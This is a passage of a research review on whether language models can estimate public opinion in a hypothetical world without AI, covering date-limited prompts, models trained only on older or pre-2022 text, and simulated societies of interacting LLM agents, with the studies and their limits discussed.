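A model told to ignore AI can follow the instruction in everything it writes and still use what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had been settled before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read the answers. The others were settled after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both sets equally well.

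The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets. Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the rest, because human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets, at 0.232 and 0.243. A comparison between models also supports this. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended earlier, scored 0.204.

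The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, which is a problem for estimates of political opinion. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress.

The models' written reasoning was a poor indicator of the remaining gap. Among the reasoning models, 98.8 per cent of the explanations did not refer to later information, yet these models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067).

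The two studies measured different things, which may explain why Li's results seem to conflict with Gao's, in which reasoning models did best. Gao's team counted how often a model switched answers, while Li's team measured whether the probabilities were suspiciously accurate. A model may work out that it should answer 2020 to the Olympics question and still shift its election forecast towards the real result. An opinion estimate is also a percentage, so Li's test is the closer analogy. If no-AI support for stricter gun laws were 54 per cent and actual support 58, a model could answer 57 without mentioning chatbots.

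The 52 per cent figure concerns the known outcomes of particular events, so it is not an estimate of *retained influence*, the share of AI's real effect on opinion that remains in a simulation meant to exclude it. Nobody has measured an equivalent figure for opinion.

### Why asking the personas is too weak a check

Economists have already used date limits to simulate surveys set in the past. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, built 200 personas from participants in a New York Fed survey and asked them about inflation at more than 50 simulated dates going back to 1990. In the prompt, they gave the model the survey date and told it not to rely on anything that happened later.

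Wu and colleagues tested the prompt by asking the personas whether they knew of six major events. No personas set in August 2001 knew of the September 11 attacks, and all those set in October did. Awareness of the pandemic rose from 5 per cent in January 2020 to 100 per cent in April. They conclude that the prompt prevents hindsight. They also report that the personas' inflation expectations were close to those of real respondents, which is better evidence, although the model had probably read about inflation in those years.

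The awareness check is too easy to pass because it asks directly about a named event, and date limits work best on direct questions. A persona's denial is also weak evidence, since it comes from the same model that may still be using the information. A persona could deny knowing about the pandemic and still put the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, the year they were held because the pandemic delayed them.

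Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, used ratings rather than personas' own reports to check whether models ignore what they are told to ignore. They paired obscure real items with invented ones that look similar, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". They told personas that they had never heard of either item and had them rate both from 1 to 7. Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on average than their invented counterparts, and the difference appeared in all five models tested. Yet in a separate test on two models, personas given the same instruction never claimed to know a real item in 96 questions per model.

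On average, personas rated real items with a bad record almost the same as the invented ones, but only because opposite errors cancelled. They rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points lower than the invented items, and real companies and civic organisations 0.44 points higher. Part of the effect may come from real names sounding more plausible than invented ones, and the study didn't test people who had never heard of the items. Even so, it shows that a persona's denial is poor evidence of ignorance, so a persona that says it has never heard of ChatGPT may still give the opinions of a public that uses it every day.

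The best current models can keep some kinds of knowledge out of their answers. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models scenes containing information their character couldn't have, such as a conversation in a language the character didn't speak. Eleven models with downloadable weights used the forbidden information in most replies, but five of six commercial models rarely did. Even so, changing the format of the scene raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of leaks from zero to 21 percentage points above chance. Leaving the information out of the prompt stopped the leaks. These prompts marked the information as off limits, whereas a model's training data doesn't mark which opinions AI influenced.

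### Asking for the opinions of an earlier year

Two studies tested dated prompts on public opinion. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question in the same country in two different years. Six models estimated how many people chose each answer, with and without a year in the prompt. Naming the year improved 20 to 44 per cent of the estimates, depending on the model, and worsened a similar share, but it helped on average when the prompt named the older year and opinion had changed a great deal since. For the larger changes in opinion, the models got the direction right in 82 to 94 per cent of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about half on democracy and social inequality.

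Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models with surveys of values in 40 countries. When the prompt gave no year, each model's answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey barely changed the answers. In countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement.

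Even without being told to ignore AI, a current model may therefore describe public opinion largely as it was before chatbots spread. That would make the no-AI figure more accurate by accident. But the model's figure for the actual world would be outdated, so the paired estimate of AI's effect would be too small. If the actual-world figure reflected only half of a 4-point AI effect, the paired estimate would be 2 points even if the no-AI figure were exactly right.

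### Removing an influence that has no label

All the successes so far involve information that someone can identify: an event with a date, a product name or a line in a scene. AI's influence on values is much more diffuse. Suppose chatbots have made people slightly more likely to mention background checks when they argue about guns. A model's training text would then contain more such arguments, most of them with no mention of AI and some from people who have never used a chatbot. Correcting for this requires knowing how common the arguments would have been without AI. An instruction to ignore AI doesn't supply that number, so a model that followed it could only subtract a guess at AI's effect.

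Training a model to respect date limits has the same problem. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on critiques that identified which parts of an answer came from after the limit. When asked for the dates of events after the limit, the trained model revealed them in 0.75 per cent of cases, down from 76.75 per cent. The improvement was smaller in encyclopedia-style passages, where the share of claims relying on later information fell from 21.8 to 14.0 per cent. The method needs a teacher that can identify claims that are too recent. This is easy for Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which happened in 2022, but the share of support for gun laws that AI caused has no such date.

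*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes another approach, still in development, in which a supervising model decides whether a given persona would know a fact. The supervising model could reject an answer that mentions ChatGPT, but it could not detect whether a plain "yes" to stricter gun laws would have been a "no" without AI.

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove information from the model itself. One method trains the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. Ding and colleagues argue that unlearning suits date limits poorly, because it erases knowledge permanently, whereas a date limit should suppress it only for one question. Permanence would be an advantage for estimating no-AI opinion, because a researcher could make a paired estimate from the original model and the altered copy.

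It is hard to choose what to erase. Lee and colleagues cite an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, which is an easier target to define because it is a specific set of books. Erasing everything written about AI would leave AI-influenced posts about guns. Erasing text that AI wrote would require a reliable way to identify it, and would still leave the views of people whom that text had persuaded. Erasing everything since late 2022 would also remove the elections and shootings that belong in the no-AI world, and using a model that never saw later text would achieve the same result more dependably.

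Li and colleagues leave open whether unlearning would suppress knowledge better than prompts do, and no published study appears to have tried it on public opinion. The awareness check would be even less useful for unlearning than for prompts. A model that had unlearned every article about ChatGPT really would not recognise the name, but its answers about gun laws might not have changed.

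## Can a model trained on text from before AI stand in?

Training text that ends in mid-2022 contains no posts drafted by ChatGPT and no news about chatbots. A model trained only on that text has none of this material to suppress, unlike a current model with a date limit in its prompt.

The model's training text also contains nothing about the elections, shootings and court rulings of the next four years, which belong in the no-AI world. A researcher would have to describe those events to the model and hope that its simulated people react as real people would have. Two studies tried something similar with COVID-19, using models whose training text ended before the pandemic.

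### Liberals and conservatives in a pandemic

Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to know whether American politics before 2020 already pointed towards the partisan split over COVID-19. There were good reasons to think the split might go the other way, with conservatives demanding masks. Psychologists have linked conservatism to a fear of contamination and a need for order, and Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

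Each prompt to GPT-3 began in the voice of a strong partisan, either a lifelong Republican who had proudly voted for Donald Trump or a lifelong Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton. The prompt then mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic and a related controversy, such as whether masks should be optional or mandatory. It ended mid-sentence with words like "I believe this is a", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and collected 500 answers per wording from each side, for a total of 179,000. A program that compares the meanings of phrases scored each answer by whether it was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea".

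A prediction counted as correct if simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in 2020 surveys. By this standard, GPT-3 was right in 84 per cent of cases. The method also worked for 35 of 37 questions on older issues such as abortion and immigration.

The result is impressive for an event the model had never read about, but the standard is lenient. The simulation only has to identify which group has the higher percentage, so guessing would be right about half the time. Suppose 80 per cent of liberals and 40 per cent of conservatives want a mask mandate. A simulation that put those figures at 51 and 50 per cent would count as correct, although it misses the liberal figure by 29 points. Estimating opinion in a world without AI requires the percentages themselves, including those for moderates and independents, whom the study left out.

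The prompts also contained some hindsight. In October 2019 nobody knew that masks would become controversial, but the researchers gave GPT-3 this information. The model had to predict which side each party would take, but not which disputes would arise. This is fair when simulating a poll, because a pollster also chooses the questions. It is more of a problem for a briefing on the years since 2022, because its writer knows only the controversies of the world with AI.

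Later knowledge could also come from the model itself. The original GPT-3 had no training as an assistant, which the researchers considered an advantage for recovering the views of an earlier period. OpenAI later released versions with assistant training and newer text, and those versions could have contained information about the pandemic. The risk therefore depends on the exact version a study uses.

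The earliest surveys about the virus found little difference between the parties, but a sizable gap had opened by March 2020. GPT-3's answers resembled the opinions people held after politicians and commentators had argued about the virus, rather than their first reactions. This is mildly encouraging for a no-AI estimate, since most opinions in 2026 also follow years of argument.

### When the simulation and history disagree

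GPT-3 got some opinions wrong. Its simulated conservatives were more likely than its simulated liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. They were also more likely to call the virus something to be afraid of.

To find out why, Kozlowski and colleagues had GPT-3 add reasons to some of its answers. The reasons for conservatives' fear often described the virus as a foreign weapon, and those for liberals' calm often expressed trust in government and scientists. The researchers suggest that a wrong prediction may be an error or may mark a point where events departed from the course that earlier debates had made likely. If politicians had presented the virus as an attack from abroad, conservatives might have become the cautious side.

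This idea is plausible, but it could excuse any failure, because correct predictions would count in the model's favour and incorrect ones would count as discoveries about history. The gap estimate has the same problem. If a pre-AI model gives 54 per cent support for stricter gun laws and a 2026 poll finds 58 per cent, AI may have caused the difference, but so may a school shooting in 2024, or the model may be wrong by 4 points.

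Hamilton and Piper (2022), in *The COVID That Wasn't*, used such a mismatch to study the news. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model from before the pandemic, and trained it further on 1,368 articles from the Canadian broadcaster CBC to imitate CBC's style. They then gave it the headline and summary of each of 5,082 CBC articles about COVID-19 from January to May 2020 and had it write the rest.

The generated articles were much more negative than the real ones. They used words such as "flu", "infected" and "sickened" more often, while CBC more often used "crisis", "emergency" and "isolation". CBC's coverage also became more positive as lockdowns began. Hamilton and Piper suggest that CBC may have been following a known tendency of news media to calm the public and support the government in a crisis.

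They checked whether the model's writing was negative in general by repeating the exercise on about 5,000 CBC articles from before the pandemic. The generated articles nearly matched the real ones in tone and were, if anything, slightly more positive. This rules out a general negative bias, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could write sensibly about the pandemic. The model often described COVID-19 as a kind of flu, and in one article it had a Toronto large-appliance plant grounding Air Canada's flights. A model that describes a new disease as a deadly flu will produce frightening articles whether or not CBC's editors were trying to reassure readers.

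The prompts also contained later knowledge. CBC's journalists wrote the headlines during the pandemic, so each headline contained some of the editorial judgement that the study was trying to isolate. One version of the experiment gave the model a description of COVID-19 that the US Centers for Disease Control published in May 2020, even for articles from January. Another version used the description available on the date of each article, which is a better design.

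The choice of background information changed the results. The difference in tone from CBC was more than twice as large with the dated descriptions as with headlines alone. A researcher giving a pre-AI model four years of news would face many more such choices and would have no real articles from a world without AI to test them against.

### Models that stop in 1930

Other researchers have built models with much earlier cutoffs. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using such models to study the psychology of people who have died. They call the simulated participants "faux individuals", according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. Surviving texts give a biased picture of the people of their period. Varnum told Scientific American that researchers could weight the models' answers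 to allow for this and compare them with other historical records.

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, one of the largest of these models (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Its training text is 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931.

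Keeping later text out of the training data proved difficult. Archives misdate some documents, and old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. The developers built a filter to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie still described Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

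Training the model to hold a conversation exposed it to more modern influence. Ordinary training examples for chatbots would have taught it modern facts and manners, so the developers began with etiquette books, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. After this stage, the smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of today's web.

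Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this with a stricter rule. They taught their model, TypewriterLM, to answer questions by training it on responses that used only words found in a passage from before 1914, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write or select some of the questions.

They also tested whether the cutoff held, by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the centuries. A similar test would be very useful for a pre-AI model. Nobody can list the opinions that AI has influenced, but if the training data contains no text from after mid-2022, it contains hardly any of that influence.

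Some of these problems would be smaller with a cutoff in 2022. Web text needs no scanning, and a copy of a web page saved in 2021 can't contain anything written later. The conversational training is also optional, because base models are better than post-trained ones at answering as individual respondents. Skipping it avoids the stage where a current chatbot would have the most influence.

### Does a cutoff make a better simulation?

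A training cutoff keeps later knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model represents the earlier period accurately. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a current model examples of old prose did not make it write in the style of the period. They tentatively concluded that a model might need to be trained on period text from the start.

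A year later, the same three researchers and several others tested this more thoroughly in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian would have described Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. The real answer comes from a book the historian published in 1922.

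The researchers scored models in two ways. One, used for models with downloadable weights, was to compare the probability of the real answer with the probabilities of wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model ranked first by this method. Its developers had also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web pages. On questions that call for a passage of writing, talkie gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for the twin.

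This is unusually direct evidence that period text makes a difference, because the two models differ in little else. But the researchers point out that style can give talkie an advantage on long answers, since a model trained on the modern web assigns low probability to old-fashioned sentences whatever they mean. English prose has changed a great deal since 1930 but very little since 2022, so a pre-AI model would gain much less from a familiar style. The test doesn't show how much of talkie's advantage such a model would keep.

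When the models answered the questions in their own words, the order reversed. The table gives scores out of 100. For questions that call for a passage of writing, the researchers set the scale so that real answers from the period would average about 90.

| Model | Filling gaps in old texts | Writing a passage | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
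| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The best commercial models did far better than talkie, although their training data includes text from after 1930. Their answers still tended towards caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that do more to review their own answers, rather than from models trained without information about later events.

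The commercial models' high scores show that ability matters a great deal, which is a reason to tell a current model to ignore AI rather than train a pre-AI one. But they don't show that AI's influence on opinion would stay out of the answers, because *Chronologic* rewards answers that fit their period, and a model can write a good imitation of 1884 while later knowledge affects the views it expresses. Li and colleagues found this kind of hidden influence in models' forecasts.

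### Who is missing from the text

A model trained on a period's writing can't be treated as a model of its public. In *Time Machine Experiments* by Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), 240 people talked to either talkie or a current model, and those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people a century ago had better morals. The researchers note that talking to such a model can change what people today think of the past but doesn't establish what people at the time believed. They warn that the model extends a partial and unevenly preserved written record.

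Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, show how uneven the historical record can be. They trained their model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, 37 per cent of which were parliamentary or legal. Words such as "he" and "his" appeared five times as often as "she" and "her". The opinions of a farm labourer's wife in 1850 are unlikely to appear in a report of a parliamentary debate.

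Many more people wrote publicly in 2022 than in 1850, but most adults still left little or no text about gun laws. Those who did write were probably more interested in politics and surer of their views. Weighting the answers by group does not fix this if the writers in a group differ from its other members. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of adults own guns, and 40 per cent of owners and 60 per cent of everyone else want stricter laws, which makes 54 per cent nationally. If only 20 per cent of the owners who write about guns online want stricter laws, a model that learned from them would give

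$$0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 60 = 48 \text{ per cent}.$$

The researcher has given gun owners exactly the right weight, and the estimate is still 6 points too low.

A cutoff in 2022 has a great advantage over one in 1930 because pollsters were already at work by 2022. The oldest poll questions that Yakura and colleagues used date from 1936, several years after talkie's text ends. With a model whose text ends in 2022, a researcher could compare the simulated answers with hundreds of polls from 2021 and 2022 and measure errors like the 6 points above. That comparison would cover only opinion up to the cutoff.

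Yakura and colleagues also note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Talkie and a current chatbot also differ in size, style and ability, so an experiment can measure the combined effect of all these differences but not the effect of the missing knowledge alone. A paired estimate comparing a pre-AI model with a current one would have the same problem, since some of the difference between their results might come from one model being better at simulating people.

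### The pre-AI models that already exist

Finance researchers have trained models with suitable cutoffs because they can't test whether a model could have predicted share prices if it has already read what happened. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a series of models with up to 4 billion parameters and a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents 12 models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for each of the same years, and each was trained as an assistant using only text from its own year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents conversational models with fixed cutoffs and downloadable weights.

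A researcher could therefore start with an existing model, but no published study appears to have used any of these models to estimate opinion in a world without AI. The two COVID-19 studies come closest, but neither tried to estimate what share of the public held a particular view.

The main drawback of the existing models is that they are small. Kelly's largest has 4 billion parameters, while GPT-3, which produced the early successes with simulated respondents, has 175 billion. Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models had 7 to 32 billion and barely beat a guess that gave every answer an equal share, so there is little reason to expect a 4-billion-parameter model to do better. Kelly found that the dated models did almost as well as unrestricted ones at choosing investments, but that task used the models' numerical summaries of text and did not require them to answer as a particular person.

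A small model is also harder to update with a summary of recent events. Yakura and colleagues kept most of their experiment to short, structured tasks, partly because talkie is less able than current models to stay coherent in a long conversation. A summary of everything relevant from 2022 to 2026 would be very long. The original GPT-3 is larger, but its training text ends in October 2019, so the summary would also have to cover the pandemic and the 2020 election.

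These are limits of the models people have built so far, and someone could train a much larger one. Kelly's series already draws on a trillion tokens of dated web text. Levine and colleagues estimate that a similar amount of text from before 1931 would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If they are right, there is enough pre-2022 text to train a pre-AI model of that quality. Someone would have to pay for the training, and companies have little commercial reason to build a model four years out of date.

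### From the cutoff to the present

Even a perfect pre-AI model would give public opinion as of its cutoff, not what opinion would be now without AI. Suppose support for a higher minimum wage rose by one point a year, from 50 per cent in 2022 to 54 per cent in 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI. A model with a 2022 cutoff would give 50 per cent and a 2026 poll would give 54, so the gap estimate of AI's effect would be 4 points when the true effect is zero.

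The gap may be longer than the cutoff suggests, because most of a model's training text was written more than a few months before the cutoff. Daryani and colleagues found a lag of several years in current models. If a model with a 2022 cutoff reproduced the opinions of 2019, it would put support for the higher minimum wage at 47 per cent, and the false AI effect would grow to 7 points.

One way to bridge the gap would be to use a series of dated models. Kozlowski and colleagues recommended training models in chronological order so that researchers could compare a culture before and after an important event. The yearly series now make this possible, but comparing the 2022 and 2024 models would not isolate AI's effect, because much else changed in those two years. It would be better to ask every model from 2013 to 2022 the same question and extend the trend to 2026. This could provide a history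 for questions that pollsters never asked before AI spread.

The extended trend would be very uncertain. Suppose opinion moves in a straight line and each of the ten models is typically wrong by 3 points in a random direction. The projection for 2026 would typically be wrong by about 3 points too, which is nearly as large as a 4-point AI effect. If opinion does not move in a straight line, the error would be larger.

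The alternative is to brief the model on what has happened since its cutoff. The COVID-19 studies give some reason for hope, since a sentence or two about the pandemic was enough for GPT-3 to predict which side liberals and conservatives would take in most disputes. But the pandemic was one event, and hundreds have happened since 2022, many of which changed how people reacted to later ones. Kozlowski and colleagues' simulated partisans also answered alone, whereas the real divide over COVID-19 grew over several weeks as politicians, commentators and voters responded to one another. A briefing can tell simulated people what happened, but they would have to influence each other to reproduce that process.

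## Can simulated societies carry opinion forward?

Opinion in the no-AI world would have kept changing after 2022 as people argued, watched television and lived through elections. A woman who hears about a school shooting may change her mind about gun laws that evening, and her brother may change his a month later because she persuaded him. A model that answers for each of them separately leaves out her influence on him.

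Researchers use *agent-based social simulation* to try to include such effects. They create many simulated people, called agents, let them influence one another over repeated rounds, and record the group's opinions at the end. The method is much older than language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace it to Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation in the early 1970s.

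### Agents that follow an equation

In the older models, an explicit rule determines how agents change their opinions. The simplest is the DeGroot model of 1974, in which agents average their opinions with their neighbours'. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate their support for stricter gun laws from 0 to 10, starting at 2, 4 and 9. Ann and Cara each talk only to Ben, who talks to both of them. In every round, each person moves halfway towards the average of the people they talk to:

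$$\text{new opinion} = \text{old opinion} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{neighbours' average} - \text{old opinion}).$$

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.875 | 4.75 | 5.625 |
| After many rounds | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

They agree on 4.75, slightly below their original average of 5, because Ben takes part in every conversation and has more influence.

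Real publics don't end up in complete agreement. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990 allows for this by having people keep part of their starting opinion. If the starting opinion and the neighbours' average each count for half, Ann, Ben and Cara settle at 3.25, 4.5 and 6.75.

A great advantage of an explicit rule for estimating no-AI opinion is that it can isolate AI's influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a rule in which the influence of a personal AI assistant is a separate term, so a researcher could set that term to zero and run the model again. But someone has to choose the strength of every influence. The agents also can't read, so a school shooting enters such a model only as a number that the researcher picks.

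### Agents that read and talk

Language models removed that restriction. The current wave of work began in 2023 with *Generative Agents*, in which Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in a small virtual town. The agents remembered past encounters, made plans and organised events together. The researchers tested the agents by interviewing them about their memories and plans and judging whether the answers were believable, which is a much easier standard to meet than accuracy.

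Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to opinion in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. Their simulation has ten agents, each with a persona and a starting opinion between −2 and +2. The program picks two agents at random. One writes a tweet about the topic, and the other reads it and reports its own view, which a separate language model converts into a number. Both agents add the exchange to their memories, which become part of their next prompts. The program repeats this 100 times.

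To carry opinion from the 2022 surveys to 2026, a researcher could connect each agent to a realistic set of friends and relatives and run the simulation in rounds, each representing a month of news and conversation. After 48 rounds, the agents would answer the survey question. They could run on a model trained only on pre-AI text, which wouldn't include what happened later.

In this simulation, the language model, not an equation, determines how much a message changes its reader's opinion, so the model has to respond to arguments roughly as people do.

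### Agents agree too easily

Chuang and colleagues chose 15 topics with accepted answers, such as whether global warming is a hoax. The agents' average opinion of the false claims fell from 0 to −1.33. Even when all ten agents began fully convinced that global warming was a hoax, they finished at about −1.3 after reading roughly ten tweets each. Real climate sceptics are much harder to persuade. Agents that answered the same question repeatedly without talking to one another drifted in the same direction, which means that much of the change came from the model and not from the conversation. The researchers suspect that the model's training as an assistant caused this drift.

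Instructing the agents to believe only what supported their existing views kept their opinions further apart. On false claims, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 1.49 to 1.24 with this instruction and to 0.60 without it. This control is useful, but it means the researcher partly decides how divided the simulated society becomes, and nobody knows which setting would suit a public without AI.

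Gun laws have no accepted answer for the agents to drift towards, but other biases could still move them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model how it had previously answered a yes-or-no question and what share of its peers disagreed, then asked for a final answer. On one set of questions about feelings towards green energy, Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from yes to no half the time when 63 per cent of its peers disagreed. For it to switch from no to yes as often, 93 per cent had to disagree. GPT-4o mini generally switched when 40 to 50 per cent disagreed, so a minority could change its answer.

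The researchers then connected 100 agents in ten different network layouts and gave 80 of them one answer and 20 the other. When the majority said no, it converted the rest in every run, usually within four or five rounds, but when it said yes, it never reached unanimity in three of the layouts. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert do not claim that people behave this way. But if simulated citizens do, asking them whether gun laws should be stricter could produce a different society from asking whether they should be looser.

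The best direct comparison with people is *DEBATE* by Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025). They recruited 2,832 Americans, divided them into groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial topics. Everyone privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale, wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three members in turn, then rated their opinion again. Removing incomplete or unusable discussions left 2,788 people in 697 groups. The researchers built digital twins of these participants and had the twins hold the same discussions.

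After talking, people's private opinions were only slightly closer together. The standard deviation within a group fell by 0.10 points on average, compared with 0.34 among twins based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The twins reacted too strongly to the other person's position. In one discussion, a participant who thought the mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires kept that opinion to the end, while their twin announced "a change of heart" and moved to the opposite end of the scale.

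Fine-tuning on the human discussions reduced the fall to 0.06, a little less than among people, and helped on topics that were not in the training data. This is one of the most encouraging results for simulated societies, but the twins still made larger errors when continuing from their own earlier messages than when responding to messages people had written. A simulation of the no-AI world has no real messages after 2022, so from then on it would always have to continue from its own.

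### The choice of model changes the society

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) ran the same discussion with six models. Ten agents with mixed views spent 20 rounds discussing government subsidies for electric vehicles. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of their opinions started at 0.47 and ended at 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. The models ranked similarly on a second issue, the four-day week.

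The researchers also surveyed the agents repeatedly without letting them talk. With Claude Opus 5, the spread fell to 0.14, almost the same as with discussion (0.16). The agents would have converged anyway, so their convergence during discussion doesn't show that they persuaded one another. With GPT-4.1, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it. The experiments were small, with ten agents and three to five runs each, but the differences between models are large.

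Firmly committed personas behaved differently. In all five models tested, every agent stayed on its original side for 20 rounds when there was no discussion. With discussion, four in ten of the Claude Opus 5 agents left their side, while the GPT-4.1 agents stayed on theirs. A researcher could therefore find that Americans without AI would have compromised on guns or stayed divided, depending on the model used.

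### Simulated and real trends

A few simulations have followed opinion over several years. *Debiasing International Attitudes* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated what Americans thought of China from 2005 to 2025. Each of 50 agents saw 50 real headlines a year, chose five articles to read and considered whether they contradicted its beliefs. At the end of each year, the agent answered a question modelled on the one Pew asks in its annual survey.

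The agents became far too negative. With GPT-4o, their average rating differed from the real one by 28.9 per cent. The researchers then had another agent point out missing context and weak arguments in each article, and gave this criticism to the reader along with the article, which cut the error to 14.3 per cent. They argue that people also check news against what they already know. This is plausible, but the researchers knew from Pew's polls that the agents needed to be less negative, and they wouldn't know which correction to make for a public that Pew can't survey.

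The agents in that study reacted to news but didn't talk to one another. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) added conversation in *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*. Their 100 agents went through the 20 quarters from 2021 to 2025. All agents learned of 258 major events, and each chose 24 news articles per quarter from a total of more than 14,000. Agents that reacted to the same article could see one another's posts and replies before they rated China from −10 to 10.

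| Version of the simulation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.58 |
| Without conversation | 0.92 |
| Without the articles | 1.10 |
| Without the major events | 1.24 |
| Without events or articles | 1.50 |

Conversation improved accuracy, though less than news did. But the "real" attitudes in this test come from a Tsinghua University index of relations between China and other major powers. The index is not a poll, and relations between two governments can worsen without the public noticing. The method also worked best with 100 agents. With 200, the error rose to 1.50, as high as with no news at all. The researchers attribute this to more polarised opinions in larger groups. This sensitivity to group size makes the method a doubtful guide to opinion in a country of more than 300 million people.

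So neither study combined conversation with polls. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) used data from the 2022 Italian election and found that simulated opinion often changed much as it does in established models such as Friedkin–Johnsen, but those models may also be wrong about Italians. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) compared its simulated voters with a real experiment on turnout and found effects of different sizes. The paper suggests they differed because the simulation lacked offline contact and everyday distractions.

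### Is believable behaviour enough?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact, and concluded that the field had not dealt with validation. Many studies relied only on someone's judgement that the agents seemed believable. Even the most rigorous did not show that the simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. By their classification, only two of the 35 aimed to reproduce people's opinions or attitudes.

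They also argue that language models make it harder to tell whether a simulation works for the right reasons. This was already a problem, because several mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, so a match with real data doesn't show that the simulation uses the right one. When agents follow an explicit rule, a researcher can at least inspect the mechanism. But if support for gun laws rises by 4 points among language-model agents, the cause is harder to find because it lies somewhere among billions of parameters.

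A model may also reproduce history it has read about rather than simulate it through the agents' interactions. Like memorised polls, this would help a simulation pass a test against real opinion, but it would also bring AI's actual effects into the simulated no-AI world. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that simulations with plausible agents may "fail under counterfactual conditions", and a world without AI is counterfactual.

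Defenders answer that simulations let researchers study societies on a larger scale and at lower cost than human experiments, and that problems such as bias and lack of variety are manageable. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) summarises this case and cites evidence that groups of agents develop shared conventions nobody programmed. This shows that interaction between agents can produce something new, but not that a human group would produce the same thing.

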